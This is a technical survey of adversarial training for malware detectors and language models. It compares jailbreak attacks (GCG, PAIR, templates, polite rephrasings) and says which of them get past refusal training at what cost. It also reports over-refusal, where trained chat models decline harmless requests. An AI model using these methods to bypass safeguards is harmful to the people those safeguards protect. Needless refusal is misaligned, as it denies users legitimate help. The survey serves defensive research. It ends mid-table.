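The attacks may only add calls, because removing or changing existing ones could break the program. They may add up to 93 calls per window, which allows more than $10^{232}$ choices of call types alone. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that attackers would want to add far fewer, since extra calls delay the harm and make the program's behaviour look unusual.

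### Adversarial training against five other defences

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training would work better with a few hundred call types than with the huge vocabulary of natural language. They replaced 14,000 of the 27,000 malicious training samples with altered versions, and compared the result with five other defences:

- **Sequence squeezing** replaces calls of similar meaning with a single representative, which halves the vocabulary. It flags a program if this changes the detector's output too much.
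- **Sequence GAN** generates 200 benign and 200 malicious call sequences with neural networks and classifies the one nearest to the input.
- **Nearest neighbour** does the same with the nearest training sequence.
- **Ensembles** average the outputs of nine models. In the subsequence version, each model reads a different stretch of calls.
- **Adversarial signatures** are runs of five calls that occur in altered malware but not in benign training programs. A single one is enough to flag a program.

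The white-box attack uses the detector's gradients, while the black-box attack uses those of a substitute model the attacker trained. The adaptive attack is a white-box attack that also accounts for the defence. The table shows, as percentages, each attack's success rate (the share of altered malware that went undetected) and the accuracy and false positives on unaltered programs.

| Defence | White-box | Black-box | Adaptive | Clean accuracy | False positives |
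|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.99 | 100.0 | 91.81 | 0.89 |
| Sequence squeezing | 13.0 | 51.4 | 61.2 | 90.81 | 0.99 |
| Sequence GAN | 49.5 | 42.6 | 86.8 | 64.55 | 3.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.2 | 43.9 | 88.3 | 87.85 | 1.32 |
| Ensemble | 52.1 | 27.0 | 80.4 | 92.59 | 0.81 |
| Subsequence ensemble | 13.7 | 43.2 | 77.3 | 92.27 | 0.84 |
| Subsequence ensemble with adversarial training | 13.7 | 43.2 | 72.8 | 92.21 | 0.85 |
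| Adversarial signatures | 24.6 | 24.6 | 88.4 | 91.81 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial training | 51.7 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 91.81 | 0.91 |

According to the paper's abstract, its methods cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%. Only the white-box results for sequence squeezing, nearest neighbour and the subsequence ensembles are consistent with that claim. No defence reduced the effectiveness of the black-box attack below 24% or that of the adaptive attack below 61%.

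Adversarial training preserved clean accuracy but gave the least protection against the black-box and adaptive attacks. It protected about as well as the plain ensemble against the white-box attack. Adding it to the subsequence ensemble helped only against the adaptive attack, by 4.5 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues object that adversarial training needs examples of an attack and may not generalise to new attacks. Their results don't fit this objection well. Half of the altered training samples came from the black-box attack, yet that attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time. Adding calls at random, an attack absent from the training data, evaded the undefended detector in 23.0% of cases and the adversarially trained one in only 0.9%.

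A more likely reason is that they generated the altered samples only once, before retraining. For their adaptive attack on this defence, they reran the white-box attack on the retrained model. Ivgi and Berant found the same weakness in offline training on text. The malware experiment is therefore good evidence against a single round of offline training, but it doesn't test training that keeps attacking the model as it learns.

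Another comparison from the same year was more favourable to adversarial training. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that most defences borrowed from image classification worked poorly on malware, but adversarial training was the exception.

### False alarms when malware is rare

Half of the programs in Rosenberg and colleagues' test set were malicious. With that balance, 91.81% accuracy and 0.89% false positives imply that the undefended detector caught about 84.5% of unaltered malware. On a real computer, malicious files are much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 files are malicious and the detectors keep the same error rates:

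| Detector | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every file | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |
| LSTM, no defence | 85 | 889 | 99.1 |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 85 | 909 | 99.1 |
| LSTM, sequence squeezing | 83 | 989 | 99.0 |

With about 100,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones, a detector that catches nothing has the highest accuracy, and fewer than one in eleven of the undefended LSTM's alarms is real. Rosenberg and colleagues describe sequence squeezing's increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate as a slight degradation, but here it adds 100 false alarms, as many as there are malicious files.

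The paper's false-positive figures may not be precise enough for such small comparisons. The false-positive rate is close to 11% of the total error for every defence, which is surprisingly constant for such different methods. An appendix also gives 98.26% accuracy for the LSTM, without explaining the difference from 91.81%.

A more useful measure is how much malware the detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate. For example, an evaluator can set the alarm threshold so that only 0.1% of benign files exceed it, then count the malicious files above it.

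### Which training attacks protect a detector of raw bytes

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) used this measure for MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a program file without running it. MalConv represents each byte by an embedding of eight numbers. Before adversarial training, it caught 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the example above, it would catch 96 of the 100 malicious files and raise about 100 false alarms.

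They trained against three attacks. *Replacement* substitutes or reorders instructions without changing what the program does. *Displacement* moves blocks of code within the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. *Padding* adds bytes at the end of the file. They also tried a "greedy" perturbation that can overwrite up to 1% of the bytes anywhere in the file, but it usually breaks the program, so it is useful only for training.

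Half of each training batch consisted of altered files. Some of these were benign, which may discourage the model from treating every altered file as malware. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 100 malicious test files and the percentage of unaltered malware detected at a 0.1% false positive rate. The displacement and replacement rows are averages over several training settings.

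| Trained on | Displacement succeeds | Replacement succeeds | Padding succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered files | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96 |
| Displacement | 14 | 15 | 65 | 95 |
| Replacement | 81 | 10 | 83 | 95 |
| Padding | 66 | 16 | 30 | 90 |
| Greedy perturbation | 67 | 22 | 54 | 86 |
| All three attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91 |

Training on displacement protected almost as well against replacement as training on replacement did, but the reverse was not true. Lucas and colleagues suggest that training on displacement or padding transfers because both attacks insert bytes chosen to mislead the model, which then learns to rely less on such bytes. Results for the greedy perturbation support this explanation. Training on it reduced the success of all three attacks, even though it does not produce working programs, but it also reduced detection the most.

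Training on all three attacks gave broad protection but lowered detection by five points. It also helped against changes left out of training, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. Under a mixture of these changes, accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the original model.

Training on random alterations helped little. Random displacement lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, while displacement guided by the model's gradient lowered it to 13%. Random replacement had no effect. Guided displacement and padding took at most 20% longer to generate than the random versions, so leaving out the guidance saved little time.

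### How strong the training attack needs to be

The attacks make repeated passes through a file. In testing, they could make up to 200 passes, but training on far weaker versions gave most of the benefit. For displacement, the results were:

| Passes per training example | Average time per example (seconds) | Displacement success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 63 | 13 |
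| 10 | 101 | 9 |

Extra passes mattered more for transfer. The padding attack succeeded 79% of the time after training on one pass of displacement and 55% of the time after training on ten.

Letting the attack change more of each file was less useful and sometimes harmful. Training with padding of up to 1% of the file size also protected against padding of 5%. But when training also included 3% and 5% padding, detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. The model separated malware from benign files so poorly that keeping false positives at 0.1% required a very high threshold, which let 83% of malware pass without any alteration.

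Most of the robustness came early in training, but further training improved detection of unaltered malware. The model detected 89.8% of it after 10,000 batches of displacement training and 94.8% after 55,000.

Even weak attacks take a lot of computation. At the original speed of the replacement attack, one pass over the training data would have taken about 31 years on a single worker. Lucas and colleagues limited the number of passes, made the code up to 16 times faster and spread the work over more than 140 workers, which reduced the time to between one and ten days. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also addresses computing time. Greedy training is faster because it doesn't have to produce working programs, but the original version was far less effective.

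### Data, features and model together

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to see how these choices interact. Each app is represented as a list of features that are present or absent, not as a sequence, and the attacker may change a limited number of them. The study used two feature sets, DREBIN, which is large and sparse, and RAMDA, which is small and dense.

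The next table shows the effect on unaltered apps. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. PGD may change features in ways that are impossible in a working app, whereas PK-Greedy makes only changes that are possible in one.

| Features and model | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, neural network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.1 |
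| DREBIN, decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| DREBIN, linear model | 86.1 | 72.6 | 85.1 |
| RAMDA, neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA, decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| RAMDA, linear model | 71.3 | 51.8 | 70.9 |

The neural network lost little with either kind of training, while the linear model lost 13.5 to 19.5 points when trained on PGD examples. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible examples blur the class boundary in regions where no real app can be. A flexible model can adapt to these examples locally, but a linear model has to shift its whole boundary.

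Training on realistic examples preserved clean performance but didn't always protect against other attacks. On DREBIN, a neural network trained on PK-Greedy gained 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack. Training on JSMA, an unrealistic gradient method, gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. On RAMDA, however, training on EvadeDroid protected the neural network well against both realistic attacks. Bostani and colleagues found that the features changed in training overlapped with those the attacks changed. This overlap probably matters more than whether the training examples could be real apps.

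Stronger training attacks weren't reliably better. Models usually misclassify JSMA's examples with less confidence than PGD's, but training with JSMA produced the more robust model in half of 240 comparisons. Training on a larger share of altered examples often helped neural networks but lowered the linear model's performance on unaltered ones. Models were often more accurate and more robust on the dataset where malware and benign apps were easier to separate.

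Results from a single setting can be misleading. A decision tree trained on RAMDA had 58.1% robust accuracy when PGD could change 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. Comparisons between models also need to account for how robust each was before adversarial training. Bostani and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = 100\cdot\frac{R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}}}{100-R_{\text{before}}}$$

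For MalConv, displacement training raised robustness to displacement from 10% to 86%, closing 84% of the gap to full robustness. Replacement training raised robustness to replacement from 74% to 90%, closing only 62% of the gap.

Two studies from 2026 examine detectors as malware changes over time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained detectors against either PGD or MalGuise, a search-based attack. Training on MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise. Quadrupling the PGD training radius didn't reliably improve robustness to MalGuise.

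*REPLICANT* (2026) compared adversarial training on examples from two attackers, one that optimises each example separately and one that learns a general strategy while trying many different alterations. Training on the second attacker's more varied examples made detectors more robust to an attacker not used in training. This training lowered the detectors' initial performance, but most of them then generalised slightly better as new malware drifted away from the training data.

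## How robustness scales with model size and training compute

Researchers usually test an attack or defence on one or two model sizes with a fixed amount of compute, which can't show whether a larger model or more adversarial training would have changed the result. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) varied model size, training compute and attack compute. Adversarial training made text classifiers of every size much more robust, and larger ones needed fewer examples. But at every size tested, an attacker could keep pace with the defender while increasing compute more slowly than the defender did.

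### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues built classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, and fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples. The Pythia models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and more capable. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and adversarially trained those with up to 7 billion.

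The six tasks are detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so accuracy on that task hardly varies with model size. An attack counts as successful only if the model classified the input correctly before the attack.

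The attacks add tokens, usually ten, to the end of a text without changing the rest. One attack repeatedly draws random tokens until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Two others choose the tokens by optimisation. Added tokens are less likely than replaced words to change the correct label. The prompts for the password and word-length tasks include an instruction to ignore anything after the input, and Howe and colleagues checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

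### Size without adversarial training

After ordinary fine-tuning, larger Pythia models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On IMDB, the stronger optimised attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

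*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found no steady trend in robustness with size across three reward models, which score the quality of a chat model's answers. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 and 8 billion, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased.

Larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently more robust when Howe and colleagues attacked them with harmful questions. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

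Extra computation for the attacker had a much more predictable effect than extra parameters. If $\rho$ is the attack's success rate and $\kappa$ the computation it uses, Howe and colleagues fit

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

With $a=1$, doubling the computation doubles the odds of success, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 2% and one of 50% to 67%. On this fit, the success rate keeps rising towards 100%, so a low success rate for a short attack is little evidence that a much longer one would fail. The success rate also rose smoothly after adversarial training.

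### Training on a growing pool of attacked texts

Adversarial training started from the fine-tuned classifiers. In each round, the attack altered 200 training texts to fool the current model, and these joined a pool of altered texts from earlier rounds. The model then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean training data. The share of altered texts rose from 20% in the first round to 80% in the fourth and stayed there.

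Sampling favours altered texts that are recent or have a high loss. The attack also gets stronger during training, going from 8 to 64 optimisation steps per text, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops finding mistakes.

Like Ivgi and Berant's online training, this procedure keeps attacking the current model. But it reuses old examples, so only 200 of the 1,000 texts in a round need a new search.

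On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. The models also remained robust to attacks that used 128 optimisation steps, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training.

Accuracy on unaltered validation texts usually stayed about the same or improved. Training on synonyms found by search often lowered it. The difference may be partly because added tokens rarely make a text's label wrong.

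### Fewer examples but more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round took more computation. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four, so attacking and training on the same texts takes about ten times as much computation in a model ten times as large. The reduction in rounds was too small to offset this increase.

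Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preregistered reanalysis of Howe and colleagues' data, estimated both effects. It covers eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and measures what it took to bring the success rate of a 128-step attack on spam detection down to 10%. For a model with $N$ parameters, the estimates are

$$\text{examples} \propto N^{-0.42}, \qquad \text{computation} \propto N^{0.60}$$

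A model ten times as large therefore needs about 38% as many examples and about four times as much computation. The two exponents are consistent, because if computation per example is proportional to $N$, total computation should grow as $N^{1-0.42}$, or $N^{0.58}$. On the other three tasks that Canale analysed, the exponent for computation was between 0.35 and 0.49.

However, as models grow, making them robust takes a smaller fraction of the compute used to pretrain them. Pretraining compute is proportional to $N$ for these models, so the fraction needed for adversarial training fell from about 0.3% for the smallest to 0.03% for the largest.

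The training schedule may exaggerate the advantage of large models. To keep compute similar across model sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five. The attack strengthened from 8 to 64 steps over each run, regardless of the number of rounds, so by the third round the largest models faced attacks of about 42 steps and the smallest about 11. Large models may have needed fewer rounds partly because the attacks on them strengthened faster.

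The four smallest models all followed the same schedule, but they are too few to settle the question. Their compute exponent was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

Initial robustness also explains some of the difference in rounds. Where large models were more robust before adversarial training, they stayed more robust, but attack success rates fell at similar speeds for all sizes, so the gap did not widen.

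### Transfer depends on distance from the training attack

Defenders rarely know in advance which attack they will face. In these experiments, robustness transferred well to attacks similar to the one used in training, and less well to less similar ones.

| Tokens added in training | Tokens added in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, at the end | Chosen by a weaker optimised attack, at the end | All sizes became more robust |
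| Optimised, at the end | Optimised, 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Optimised, at the end | Optimised, at the beginning | No size was reliably robust |
| Random, at the end | Optimised, at the end | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%, and large ones improved less |

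Large models stayed robust when the added tokens were moved slightly away from the end, while small models did not, but the size required also depended on the task. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed robust to the move on spam but not on the harder task of choosing the more harmless conversation. The result for tokens at the beginning is less certain because Howe and colleagues ran that compute-heavy test on Pythia spam classifiers with only one random seed.

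A model that learns to ignore strange text at the end of an input would produce this pattern, since ignoring the ending doesn't help when the strange text comes first. Howe and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the random tokens. They suspect that small models make simple mistakes on unexpected endings, and that random examples are enough to correct these. Optimised examples may be needed to correct the mistakes that remain in large models.

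Training on random tokens was a poor substitute for training on tokens found by search, even for small models. In Canale's reanalysis, the optimised attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time after random-token training, for every model size and task.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that training chat models against jailbreaks that add a short piece of text to the prompt also protects them against jailbreaks that add longer text. Protection against other types of attack varied by model.

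### What the offence-defence slope means

Howe and colleagues also examined what happens when both sides spend more. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker then needs per text for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes, they plot the relationship for each model as a line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line and $c$ sets its height. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by $2^s$ to maintain the same success rate. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, that is only 1.41 times as much. The defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold.

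The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size, so the attack succeeds more often if the attacker and defender both double their compute. The slopes were even lower when the test used a different attack or placed the tokens elsewhere.

The defender uses compute $D$ once to protect against all attackers, while $A$ is the compute needed to attack a single text. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't mean that attacking takes less total compute than defending. The individual points are also uncertain, because 2% of the 500 test texts is only ten texts.

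Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models could eventually favour the defender, based on a comparison of the lines for different models rather than on the slopes. As models get larger, the lines move up and to the left, so the attacker needs more computation to overcome a given amount of defence. If this trend continued far enough, attacking would take more computation than defending. This is an extrapolation, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested.

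The line would move up somewhat with model size even if larger models were no more robust. Suppose a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds and withstands the same number of attack steps. Both $D$ and $A$ then rise tenfold. With a slope of 0.5, a tenfold increase in $D$ on the smaller model would have multiplied $A$ by only 3.2. The larger model's line is therefore about three times higher just because the model takes more compute to run. Howe and colleagues also plot $D$ and $A$ as shares of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia.

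Canale's figures also suggest a real gain. A 128-step attack uses about the same share of pretraining computation at every Pythia size, while the share needed to defend against it fell about tenfold as the models grew. But the training schedule may account for some of this. There is also weak evidence that the computation needed for defence rises faster among the larger models ($p=0.06$), which would make the extrapolation too optimistic.

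A cheaper way to generate training examples, such as perturbing embeddings, might improve the slopes for the defender.

### Counting the cost of cheaper attacks

The slope describes the resources put into a single type of attack, but a real attacker can switch to another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the resources needed for three attacks on chat models. They didn't test Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers, so their results provide only indirect evidence about the extrapolation.

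Most evaluations report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, so a model that gives a harmful answer on the first attempt gets the same score as one that first does so on the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those of any model that helps the attacker and of a judge model that decides whether the answer is harmful. They report the average computation per request at which an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

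The table gives this figure for Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of operations, followed by the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Parameters | Optimised added tokens | Requests rewritten by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

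The compute needed for the optimised attack rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compute needed for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. Against the largest model, templates reached a 50% success rate with less than 6% of the compute that optimised tokens needed. Measuring attacks by compute therefore supports the finding that larger models are harder to attack with optimised tokens, but it weakens the case that size generally favours the defender. An attacker can choose the working attack that needs the least compute, and size gave little protection against templates.

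Most of the 20-fold increase is probably due to the extra compute needed to run a larger model. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, and the compute for each step of the optimised attack grows roughly in proportion to model size. Only the rest of the increase comes from extra steps, but the attack's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, which shows that the larger model was more robust.

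The 2.8-fold increase for templates is harder to interpret because the judge has 8 billion parameters for every target. It uses most of the compute in attacks on the smallest model, so total attack compute rises by a smaller factor than the compute used to run the target.

A count of operations also leaves out the work of inventing a template. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made prompts would count as an attack that takes no computation, but argues that such prompts are of limited value because developers are likely to block them in newer models. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records computation, number of queries and elapsed time, because an attack that needs little of one may need a lot of another.

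Attackers can also avoid some of the compute needed to attack a large model by optimising the adversarial tokens on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised tokens on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The method is limited because further optimisation on the small model soon stopped helping.

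More training doesn't necessarily make a chat model harder to attack. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model went through three stages of training after pretraining, and it was most robust after the first, in which it learned from example answers. Training on human preferences then raised the success rate of attack templates from 50% to 67%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90%.

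Safety training also gave uneven protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on adversarial requests in ordinary language. After this training, the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded fell from 98% to 75% for attacks that rewrote the request, and from 86% to 83% for those that used templates. It rose from 36% to 67% for attacks that used optimised tokens, which look nothing like ordinary language.

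## Chat models trained to refuse under attack

A chat model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rewords the request or adds text to it; the altered request is called a jailbreak. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on jailbreaks, with a refusal as the correct answer. It has made open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters much harder to jailbreak. However, many of the trained models also refuse harmless requests, a problem that the most common benchmarks hardly detect.

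### Losses on harmful and harmless requests

An attacker of a text classifier usually wants any wrong label, whereas an attacker of a chat model wants a particular harmful answer. A training example therefore consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$. Each training step searches for the altered request $\hat x$ that makes $\hat y$ most probable, then updates the model to make $\hat y$ less probable and $y$ more probable in reply to $\hat x$.

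Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, minimised the sum of three losses:

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first, the "away" loss, penalises the harmful answer, and the second, the "toward" loss, rewards the refusal. The third is the ordinary loss on a harmless request $x_u$ with a useful answer $y_u$. Without it, a model could keep the other two low by refusing everything.

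Their method, R2D2, finds $\hat x$ with GCG, a search that appends optimised tokens to a request. GCG needs about 20 minutes for one request to a model with 7 billion parameters, so running it from scratch for every update would take too long. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 altered requests. Each update draws eight of them, runs five more search steps on each against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the requests varied.

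Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in this way for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model known for its safety training. An attack counts as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, even if it does so badly. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

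Training on shorter attack text also saves time. According to *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, a model can learn to resist additions of $M$ tokens by training on additions whose length is proportional to $\sqrt M$. In real chat models, attack success rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the additions in the attack and in training. Doubling the training length therefore keeps the ratio the same against additions four times as long. The proof concerns simplified linear transformers, and the rule covers only text added to the end of a request.

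### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with gradient steps on the embeddings, as FreeLB does for BERT. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, finds

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon\text{ for every token }i}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

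in ten steps and then minimises

$$\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The refusal $y$ is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and training uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

Unlike R2D2's away loss, CAT's can keep falling without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. At a probability of 1%, R2D2's away loss is already down to 0.01 and can barely fall further, whereas the logarithm in CAT is −4.6. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's version gave a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness, but their own version tended to dominate training until models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore limit the away and toward losses, so that reducing either one below a set value brings almost no further benefit.

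By their count, GCG takes 2,570 passes through the model to alter one request, while the embedding search takes 20. They estimate that R2D2 training takes about 700 times as many passes in total as CAT. That ratio is probably too high, because they assumed that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 altered requests each, which is 16 times as many requests in total as Mazeika and colleagues describe. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 128 processor-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on a model of the same size, a tenfold difference.

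A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless examples. It compares the model with its original version $p_0$ and minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h=2$, where the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times its value in the original model without an attack. Raising the ratio further increases the loss, so training does not push the model to become ever more certain of refusing.

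The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each of three attacks succeeded, along with two measures of usefulness. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the 40 harmless requests are everyday ones such as "Tell me a story". AutoDAN, like PAIR, produces more varied jailbreaks than GCG does.

| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
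|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Ordinary | 69.4 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Ordinary | 38.9 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 38.3 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 54.3 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 65.0 | 90.0 |
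| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

Robustness to embedding perturbations transferred well to tokens added by GCG, even though the perturbation radius was usually only 5 to 10% of the average embedding length. It transferred less reliably to PAIR. CAT did not change PAIR's success against Phi-3-Mini and changed it little against Mistral.

Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but no perturbations changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points in either direction, so the perturbations made the models robust. Xhonneux and colleagues report no comparison with random noise, which accounted for much of the benefit in the LSTM experiments. The embedding attack broke every model when the perturbation had no limit, so they found no sign of gradient masking.

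### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model normally receives text inside a chat template, fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Safety tests use the template, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions) don't, so a model can refuse most requests in conversation and still do well on both. ARC is even less informative about refusals because it compares the probabilities of the listed answers and the model never writes a reply.

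R2D2 had this problem. Its model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model built from the same base, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's model answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance, because it scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

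The wording of the training data explains part of the failure. Most of the harmful requests are commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse a type of sentence. Attackers can exploit this with politely worded harmful requests, which succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2 and never against the embedding-trained Zephyr, although the automatic judge missed some harmful answers.

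Running MMLU with the chat template reveals only part of a model's over-refusal. In this setup, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 questions (5%), compared with more than half of the everyday requests. Exam questions seldom trigger the shortcut because they don't resemble the harmful requests in the training data. A test for over-refusal therefore needs harmless requests that look similar to harmful ones.

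Training on a single fixed refusal may also make such shortcuts easier to learn. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the model's own response to the plain harmful request as the training target for the jailbroken version. This resembles virtual adversarial training, except that the jailbreaks come from existing public datasets instead of a search against the current model during training.

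### Adding rephrased requests

An embedding perturbation of limited size stays close to the original wording, while a jailbreak can reword the whole request. Dékány and colleagues therefore start the embedding search from a rephrased request. If $R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings, MixAT trains on points from

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The rephrasings use 40 persuasion strategies from an attack called PAP. On average, half of the training batches start from a rephrased request and half from the original.

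They tested each model on 40 harmful requests with seven attacks, one of which was just the plain request. The table's last column shows the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to detect over-refusal. MT-Bench scores are out of 100 here, and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | GCG | PAIR | Any attack |
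|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Ordinary | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
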